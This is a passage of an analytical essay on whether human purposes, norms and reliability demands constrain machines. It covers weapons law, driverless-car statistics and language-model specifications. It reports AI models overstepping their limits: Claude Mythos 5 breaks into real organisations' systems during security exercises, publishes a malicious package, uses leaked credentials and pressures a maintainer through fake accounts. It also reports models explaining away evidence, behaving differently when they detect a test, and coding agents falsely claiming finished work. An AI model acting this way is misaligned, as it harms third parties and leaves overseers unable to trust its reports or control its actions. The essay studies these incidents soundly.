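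The 9% figure is more favourable to the constraint account, because it suggests that people who can change what a model has learned about the grader can change its behaviour a great deal. This influence lasts only while the model's learned purpose is tied to a grader that rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues warn that when no grader is present, such a model's behaviour may have no connection to what its developers intended.

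### Exercises that reached real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which people had given Claude models fairly clear tasks. The models were doing capture-the-flag security exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. In the prompts, the models were given a fictional target and told that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error they did have access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

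The exercises were intended to measure how well the models could hack in a closed environment, but the specified purpose was to get the flag. Anthropic explained in its first report in July that the exercises prescribed no particular method. None of the prompts identified which systems were off limits.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, and the sub-goals multiplied much as Fourie's account would predict. To get the flag, the model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. That required an account, which required an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems, which probably all belonged to security companies checking new packages,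 installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. This fits Samuel's view and, in one respect, supports the constraint account, because people had chosen the flag that the models were pursuing.

It did not tell the model where to stop. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, although the evidence pointed the other way. When Anthropic showed each piece of this evidence to a separate copy of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted what it found in whatever way allowed it to carry on.

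Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional company. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it was attacking a real system, but it continued in most of Anthropic's replays. The goal that people had assigned therefore did not determine how far a model would go in pursuing it.

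Wiener's worry about time applies here as well. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody at Anthropic stepped in. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the first three incidents only when it later searched about 141,000 runs. It did not discover the fourth, which happened in January, until August.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with changes to find out what would have stopped the model. Hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Stating outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task did the same in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model received, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since.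 None of the replays without a reminder stopped.

These measures didn't change the model's goal, which was still to get the flag. They gave it either a clear instruction about which means were acceptable or a fact it couldn't explain away. Anthropic also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, a precaution that wouldn't have changed the goal either.

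A human purpose therefore narrows what a machine is likely to do, but is not enough to constrain it. For a robot vacuum in a small flat, that narrowing may be all anyone needs. A more capable machine can pursue the same purpose by a much wider range of means, including many that the people who set the purpose would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Noorman and Johnson can still say that people are responsible for what happens next, because people decided what to specify, how to train the machine and where to deploy it. The incidents support that claim, but not the stronger one that a machine will stay within human purposes because it has no others.

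People can also use training to change how a model pursues a goal. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic partly attributes the lower rates to training tasks that are impossible to complete properly, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure.

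Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and made one version of the model with them and one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Its staff wanted a model that was pleasant to work with and knew when to give up, but they gave more weight to pleasantness. Anthropic now considers this a mistake and says it won't accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

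## How far do norms in design and law bind machines?

When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it added a norm to a purpose, and the model mostly followed the norm while the reminder was recent. People can apply norms to a machine at three points. Professional duties, technical standards and official reviews direct the people who develop it. Rules and trained habits guide the machine itself. Laws, orders and contracts govern the people who use it. A norm can be followed at one point and broken at another, as when an officer sends a carefully reviewed drone to attack a crowded market.

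### Norms that machines depend on

Radder, in *Why Technologies Are Inherently Normative*, argues that no machine can do without norms. In his sense norms are socially embedded, so anyone who breaks one may face some sanction. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A technology has to perform its function for some time and in a range of situations. A device that worked once and never again would hardly count.
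2. Whether it does so depends on its surroundings as well as its parts. A washing machine needs clean water, safe electricity, a drain, someone who knows how to use it and someone who can repair it.
3. Those surroundings include people, and people's behaviour can change at any time. If the owner loses her job and the electricity company cuts her off, the machine no longer washes anything.
4. So a technology keeps working only if the people around it behave in ways that support it and don't disturb it. Someone has to make sure that they do.

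Radder thinks this "ought" is real, and not merely conditional like needing flour to bake a cake, because people who follow the norm serve something they value, a working machine. Meeting the machine's conditions may be wrong if it conflicts with more important values.

Machines can also carry norms that they don't need in order to work. Radder discusses Winner's example of the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and the poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars, away from a popular beach. Higher bridges would have carried the road just as well, so the norm, if there was one, came from Moses. Critics replied that people could reach the beach by train and by other bus routes. If they are right, even a norm built into the bridges didn't bind people very tightly.

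Radder's argument supports the constraint account less than his paper's title suggests. The norms he describes help the machine work, like the rule that keeps warehouse staff out of the robots' aisles. The constraint account needs norms that restrict the machine, and his argument doesn't show that there must be any. Radder leaves open what the norms for a particular machine will be, who will enforce them and whether anyone will obey. Restrictions arise when what the machine needs to work conflicts with something people care about more, and they decide to change the machine or do without it.

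### From a norm to something engineers can test

To restrict the machine itself, engineers have to turn a norm into a requirement they can check. Suppose a city allows delivery robots on its pavements as long as they keep out of pedestrians' way. This norm is easy to understand but too vague to test a robot against, so the engineers might go through several versions of a more precise requirement.

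| Version | Requirement | Case that forces a revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop when a pedestrian comes within two metres, and wait until they have gone | The robot is waiting on the sloped part of the kerb, and a wheelchair user in the road needs the slope to get onto the pavement |
| 2 | As version 1, but if the robot is blocking a slope, doorway or narrow gap, back away from it | A small child is standing just behind the robot |
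| 3 | As version 2, but never move towards anyone closer than half a metre | The wheelchair user is in front and the child is behind |

Even if the first version of the robot passed 500 tests on a practice track, it would still leave the wheelchair user waiting in the traffic, because it stops when she comes within two metres and then blocks her way. More runs of the same test would not have exposed the mistake. To find it, someone had to know that the robot is meant to keep out of people's way so that they can get through.

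The second version is also harder to check. The robot now has to recognise a sloped kerb and judge the width of a gap, so the engineers need new tests that include wheelchairs and prams. After the third version, they might stop trying to write a complete rule and have the robot call a remote operator when its instructions conflict. The city would then need to make sure an operator was available.

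Radder gives two reasons why even people who accept a norm can't work out what to do from the norm alone. The norm doesn't specify every situation in which it applies, and it may conflict with another norm. People deal with both problems by judging the circumstances. Engineers designing a robot have to make many of these judgments in advance, even though the robot will encounter circumstances they haven't thought of.

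At every stage, the delivery robot is an implicit ethical agent, like Moor's cash machine, and does no moral reasoning. Moor contrasted such machines with explicit ethical agents, which would represent ethical considerations and use them to work out what to do. An explicit agent might back off the slope without any rule about slopes, because it had worked out that the woman needed to get by. Moor's further category, full ethical agents, also have consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do. Johnson and Floridi disagreed largely about whether a machine needs these.

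An explicit agent, which reasons about ethics, would save the engineers from revising their rule after every surprise. But it would be harder to approve, because an inspector would have to assess its judgement instead of measuring whether it stopped at two metres.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The American rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment", which already applied to the carrier drone, comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) revises the 2012 original. The directive covers weapons from design to use, so it applies to both developers and commanders. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

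It also does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, pointed out that the revision again did not clarify the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. An officer who approves every target and an officer who approves a type of target for a whole afternoon could both say they had complied.

Other governments are hardly more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The vagueness has some merit, because a single phrase has to cover both a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town, and the pavement robot shows what tends to happen to precise rules. But each service may interpret "appropriate" for itself, so an inspector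 can't find a weapon in breach of it.

Much of the directive is more definite:

- **Time and place.** A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit what the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Engineers can test whether a drone turns back at the edge of a ten-kilometre square.
- **Controls.** Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
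- **Approval.** Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts. It needs senior approval again before the forces receive it.
- **Changes.** If a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, so that it falls outside what the officials approved, it has to go through both approvals again.

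The rule about changes matters most for machines that learn, because their earlier tests can go out of date. The directive requires the services to watch for changes that call for more testing, but lets them decide when a difference is substantial.

The Pentagon divides weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous ones, according to the law and policy website Just Security. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals. Neither do supervised systems that protect a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects rather than people. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer an exempt label, though officials have to document why a weapon is exempt.

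The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. If an army deliberately used an AI agent to break into an enemy's database, as Mythos 5 broke into a company's, the agent would need none of these approvals. Other rules, including the law of war, might still restrict it.

There is a little evidence about whether developers follow some of the softer norms. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six principles for responsible AI, which included testing and continuous monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements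 were not in line with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The lapses happened because the memo was only guidance and the office that teaches developers about it had filled three of its ten posts. Like Radder's washing machine, the norms meant to govern weapons apparently need people to maintain them. Officials told the investigators that they would do better with more access to people who knew the guidelines.

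In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. At about the same time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the draft passed, the phrase would not necessarily be any clearer, but it would be harder to remove, because officials can rewrite a directive themselves while only Congress can change a statute.

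### Rules in Europe and at the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to stating what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement, too, can lapse in policing, migration and border control if the law considers it disproportionate.

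An inspector could check most of these requirements, such as whether the system has a way to stop it. It is harder to check whether the overseer can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the machine. Designers can display a warning about this tendency, but the evidence on human supervisors gives little reason to expect a warning to keep anyone alert. Another article of the Act therefore requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

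Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to autonomous weapons.

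Governments have been trying to write rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Whoever uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But countries have not agreed on a set of prohibitions and restrictions specifically for autonomous weapons.

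In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on what such rules might contain. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, states that the delegations of these two countries, which are among the world's largest military powers, got two requirements removed from the draft. One required a human to verify a target picked by AI before a strike, and the other required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably". The constraint account expects people to make these demands of machines.

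The countries met in Geneva in November and agreed, early on Saturday the 21st, to spend two years developing an international instrument. Most wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used "develop" instead. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

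Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The norm that most governments say they want will therefore not be law for at least two more years. The governments most reluctant to accept it include some whose weapons it would restrict most.

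### When the weapons change the norm

All these norms are texts that people deliberately wrote. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, argue that armies also create norms by what they do. They define norms broadly as standards of appropriateness, and think these often grow out of practices, or patterned ways of doing things, without anyone debating or approving them.

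Bode and Huelss use the armed drone as their main example. No treaty bans drones, so whether a strike is lawful depends on how an army carries it out. Once some states had drones, they came to regard targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, a considerable departure from earlier views. Governments also justified the strikes with competing interpretations of legal standards, such as when a threat is imminent enough to allow self-defence. Bode and Huelss think states now agree less about what those standards mean than they did ten years earlier, although nobody negotiated the change.

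If autonomous weapons have the same effect, the norm that should limit them will loosen while diplomats are still discussing it. This resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, in which ends are adjusted to fit means. Bode and Huelss attribute the change to the way people and machines work together, and do not claim that technology makes it inevitable.

Recent events partly fit their argument. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that, according to a *New York Times* investigation, human operators sent the drone towards the station and AI then picked the target, probably some propane tanks. The strike is evidence of what a weapon did, but not yet evidence that anyone has come to think such strikes appropriate.

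A change in American doctrine is closer to what Bode and Huelss have in mind. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised, but did not publish, its guidance on how the armed forces choose targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the guidance describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and humans monitor. The reasons given in the guidance are the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress. The guidance also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and needs clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

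When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official answered that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The answer can be read as evasive, since the doctrine describes a different future, but it is also a sign that the norm still has some force. Officials who felt free to let machines choose targets would not need to deny doing so. Radder makes a similar observation about a burglar who prefers to work at night, and so adjusts to a norm even while he breaks it.

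Practice can also tighten norms. Bode and Huelss themselves recall that countries came to abhor and regulate chemical and nuclear weapons after armies had used them. Blinding lasers support the constraint account even better, because governments banned them before they were fully operational. Autonomous weapons have probably passed that stage. Blinding lasers were also a fairly distinct kind of device, whereas armies add autonomy to existing weapons one function at a time, so it is hard to say when a ban should have applied.

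### A dispute over who sets the limits

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also set norms through their contracts. In February 2026 a disagreement over contract terms became public between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

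Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence. He objected that the AI models of the time were not reliable enough to run them, and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. The department held that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

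The government then made its position general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

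The two sides agree that military AI should be reliable. The memorandum requires it to be reliable, robust and controllable, and holds commanders responsible at every level. Amodei also objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. They disagree about who decides whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use. The department can argue that officers answer to elected leaders and company executives don't. A company can argue that it knows the faults of its own models best, and that an engineer who believes a product is unsafe for some purpose has a professional duty, which Nagenborg and colleagues would recognise, not to supply it for that purpose.

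A practical difficulty also arises when a norm is built into the model instead of the contract. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to choose human targets. The company can't switch the model off and never interferes with it after delivery, yet the model still refuses when an officer orders it to choose one. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether this would count as preventing the use of the system. However, it calls for steerability, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and this suggests that the government should decide what the model refuses.

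This is the kind of continuing negotiation Noorman saw in the arrival of drones, and the parties were far from equal. The government could cancel contracts and damage Anthropic's other business, while Anthropic could decline to sell. Other firms were willing to supply the Pentagon, so one company's refusal restricted its own models more than military AI in general. A norm in a statute would apply whichever supplier won the contract.

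### Norms inside a language model

Engineers can't give a language model a list of cases like the pavement robot's, because people use the model for almost anything. Developers instead describe how they want the model to behave and train it to come closer to that description. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, at the end of October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

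The other norms build on faithfulness to human intent. A model should serve what people value, and an instruction is normally the best evidence of that, though not conclusive. If someone asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, it should notice that they probably don't want to lose the only copy of the accounts. OpenAI keeps some firm boundaries that instructions can't override, and everything the model does is subject to human oversight. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

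OpenAI made the change because it thinks more capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers. It is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. In Moor's terms, the company is moving its models from implicit towards explicit ethical agents. It gives up some of a rule's precision in the hope that the model will handle the cases of the wheelchair user and the child without a third version.

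But a model may be able to state a principle and explain the reasons for it without acting on it. The gap can be large, as a test of another company's model showed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, giving it internet access with the safeguards that normally limit its hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports that this did no harm.

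The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, which suggests that it hadn't simply mistaken the project for part of the test. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that this would be harmful. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

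A plain statement of fact had changed what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays of the earlier incidents, but it made no difference in the institute's scenario. So developers can't assume that information that activates a norm in one task will activate it in another.

One explanation is that the model's answers and actions come from partly separate things it has learned. Training on conversations rewards sensible answers to questions about harm, while training on long tasks rewards finishing the task. A model could do well at both without applying what it learned about harm when it carries out tasks. The institute's result doesn't prove this explanation, but it does show that a model that can recognise a harmful act won't always avoid it. Moor's explicit ethical agent must act on its moral reasoning, so on this evidence Mythos 5 could do some of that reasoning without being such an agent.

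People also break norms they sincerely accept, and Radder thinks a norm must be possible to break. But a person who is caught usually faces some sanction, from a colleague's disapproval to prison, and expecting this deters many people. Developers can retrain a model or restrict its access, but any blame or punishment falls on people. That is a reason to direct norms at the people who decide what a model may access. The institute's test could affect a real project only through an internet connection, which people had left open.

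The institute also ran the scenario on newer Claude models, which attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. Better training may have strengthened the norm in them, or they may have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. A test can't show which explanation is right, because the two predict different behavior only when a model is working on a real task and identifies it as real.

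## Does the demand for predictability hold machines back?

A norm restrains a machine only if the machine will follow it. Tests can mislead people about whether it will, because some AI models detect when they are being tested. People who can't foresee what a machine will do can still refuse to use it, and on the constraint account this refusal is a limit in its own right. How much it limits machines depends on what people insist on knowing beforehand.

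### Determinism, predictability, reliability and understandability

Someone who wants a machine they can count on may want it to be predictable, reliable, deterministic or understandable. A machine is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, and understandable if people can explain why it did what it did. A machine can have some of these four properties and lack others.

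| Machine | Deterministic? | Predictable? | Reliable? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts-and-crosses program with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum that turns in a random direction at every wall, but covers the floor in the end | No | The clean floor, but not the path | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum that jams on the same rug every morning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neural network that reads handwritten postcodes | Yes | How often it errs, but not on which envelope | Yes | No |

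*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives a noughts-and-crosses program as an example of AI that people can verify completely from its source code, but few useful machines are that simple.

Even a deterministic machine can be hard to predict. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software doesn't wear out the way hardware does. Its faults are there from the first day, and the same input in the same state triggers the same fault every time. But the inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when one will expose a fault, so the failures of an aircraft's software would seem random to its passengers.

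### Machines that never surprise their builders

The design researcher Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the demand for predictability has kept the autonomy of machines low. He observed that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human intervention inside limits that its builder has set. His explanation runs like this:

1. Builders want a reliable machine, above all when they have spent a great deal on it, as NASA did on the Mars rover Curiosity.
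2. A reliable machine has to perform predictably.
3. Builders therefore restrict what the machine deals with, give it a fixed set of tasks and avoid anything that could surprise them.
4. This also rules out good surprises, so researchers have had little reason to work on machines that could set themselves new tasks.

Kazakçı thinks a truly autonomous machine would need what he calls conceptive intelligence, the ability to form the idea of something that doesn't exist and then find a way to make it. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, imagined a human-powered flying machine centuries before engineers built one that worked. Kazakçı finds no such ability in standard AI methods. Decision programs rank options that somebody has already listed, and learning programs find patterns in examples already collected for them.

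The second step is hasty. The vacuum that turns at random is reliable although nobody can predict its path, because its owner only needs to predict that the floor will be clean. A better reason to think that reliability and conceptive intelligence conflict is that a machine can only be reliable at some task. A machine that invents its own tasks has nothing to be reliable at, and its buyers could not say what would count as a failure.

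Builders welcome surprises when they can check them easily. Some people now use AI agents to search for unknown security flaws, and an agent that found only what its users expected would be useless to them. They can test a flaw the agent reports before they rely on it. This fits the weaker position that Johnson and Noorman took in Technology and Society, that people may accept a machine they can't fully predict if it is reliable and safe enough for its task. People then have to find out how reliable the machine is.

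### How long a machine has to run without failing

Statisticians have a simple rule for judging a machine that has never failed. It rests on the following reasoning:

1. Suppose the machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. If *p* were large, a long run without failures would be very unlikely. By the usual standard, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest believable *p* is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
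3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the delivery robot passed all 500 of its tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/500, or about one encounter in 167. At that rate, a robot that met 200 pedestrians a day might fail about once a day.

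Even this modest conclusion assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the machine stays the same and that someone would have noticed a failure. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

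The rule is very demanding when failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

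Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given level. With *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

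Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to prove, before selling self-driving cars, that the cars would cause no more deaths than human drivers do. They called for other testing methods and for regulations that could change as evidence came in.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock required. Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

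This doesn't settle the question about deaths. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles; after two, it is about 580 million. The human death rate in the calculation also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. The company has also changed its software, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the current one.

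The evidence on injuries is much stronger. According to Waymo, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025, far too large a difference to be luck. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Researchers outside the company found something similar in a smaller set of data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a safety institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

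Regulators and passengers did not require proof of reliability before accepting Waymo's cars. The cars were carrying the public long before they had driven far enough for anyone to estimate their rate of fatal crashes. Much of the better evidence exists only because people accepted weaker evidence first.

Yampolskiy thinks people are unlikely to tolerate a machine's mistakes even if it makes no more of them than a person would. Waymo's record is some evidence against this. Its cars have been in about 185 injury crashes, including those that were someone else's fault, and they continue to carry passengers. Human drivers would have had far more of these crashes. But an average can hide things that people care about. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, mentions driving that looks negligent and the transfer of risk from one group to another. If driverless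 taxis halved the number of deaths but killed more cyclists than human drivers do, cyclists would have good reason to object.

### Making a machine predictable by giving it less to do

Aircraft software has to meet a reliability standard too strict to prove in practice by testing. Butler and Finelli discuss a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before it failed, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years to see one failure.

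Two shortcuts don't help. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as engineers remove its bugs. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the program and take a vote among their outputs. This gives the required reliability only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can show this by experiment at such low failure rates.

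Aviation authorities therefore also look at how engineers write the software. Under DO-178C, the standard they generally accept, engineers must trace every requirement for the most critical programs to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program may reverse the engines' thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, engineers need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

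These rules make the program easier to predict by keeping out anything that nobody asked for, which is what Kazakçı complained about, but they don't prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Neural networks fit the rules badly because engineers can't trace an individual connection to a requirement. To use one in a critical system, they have to justify its safety another way or put it behind a simpler program that can overrule it.

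An approved operating domain similarly makes a car's surroundings more predictable. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. This reduces the situations a car can meet and makes past miles a better guide to future ones, since both are driven on the same streets. Moving to another city brings back some of the uncertainty.

The restriction narrows the conditions in which the car can drive, but within its domain it still drives without anyone at the wheel. The demand for predictability therefore reduces the car's task without adding supervision. This limit is also much looser than a ban, because engineers can widen the domain as evidence accumulates.

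### Weapons and the enemies who study them

An army can restrict where it sends a weapon, but it can't control what the weapon meets there. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers only safety, not law or morality. Scharre says that people who can't supervise a machine continuously can keep control of it only if they can predict what it will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong.

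The damage a failure can do depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes someone to step in. If a thermostat fails while its owner is away, she can do nothing until she gets home, but she only finds a cold house. An autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type could have the same fault, so a whole fleet might fail together and perhaps attack its own side.

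Better testing reduces this risk, but Scharre thinks testing can't eliminate it, because a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can check. Another difficulty is that the 3/*n* rule assumes the tests are a fair sample of what the machine will meet later. An enemy who finds an input that makes the weapon fail will supply it as often as possible, so even a million successful tests might be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in the next battle.

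Scharre therefore prefers to keep a person in the loop to authorise each engagement, combining the machine's speed with human flexibility. He allows that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings. Schraagen and Wood defend weapons that people restrict before use. They are in effect relying on people to predict what a weapon will do, because no one can correct it later. That seems reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but it is harder to defend for a complex weapon, whose operators may not know in which conditions it will stop behaving well.

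Governments disagree about whether to write such a demand into law. The American and Russian delegations had it removed from the UN draft, but their armies still have reason to reject weapons that behave erratically, because no commander wants a drone that might attack her own troops. That motive protects her soldiers better than it protects enemy civilians, which is one reason to want the requirement in a treaty.

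### How much people let AI agents do

Programmers have adopted AI coding agents quickly, although nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do with a task. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Surveys cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Anthropic found that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

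Developers use agents even though the agents sometimes fail. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use them, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. But 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

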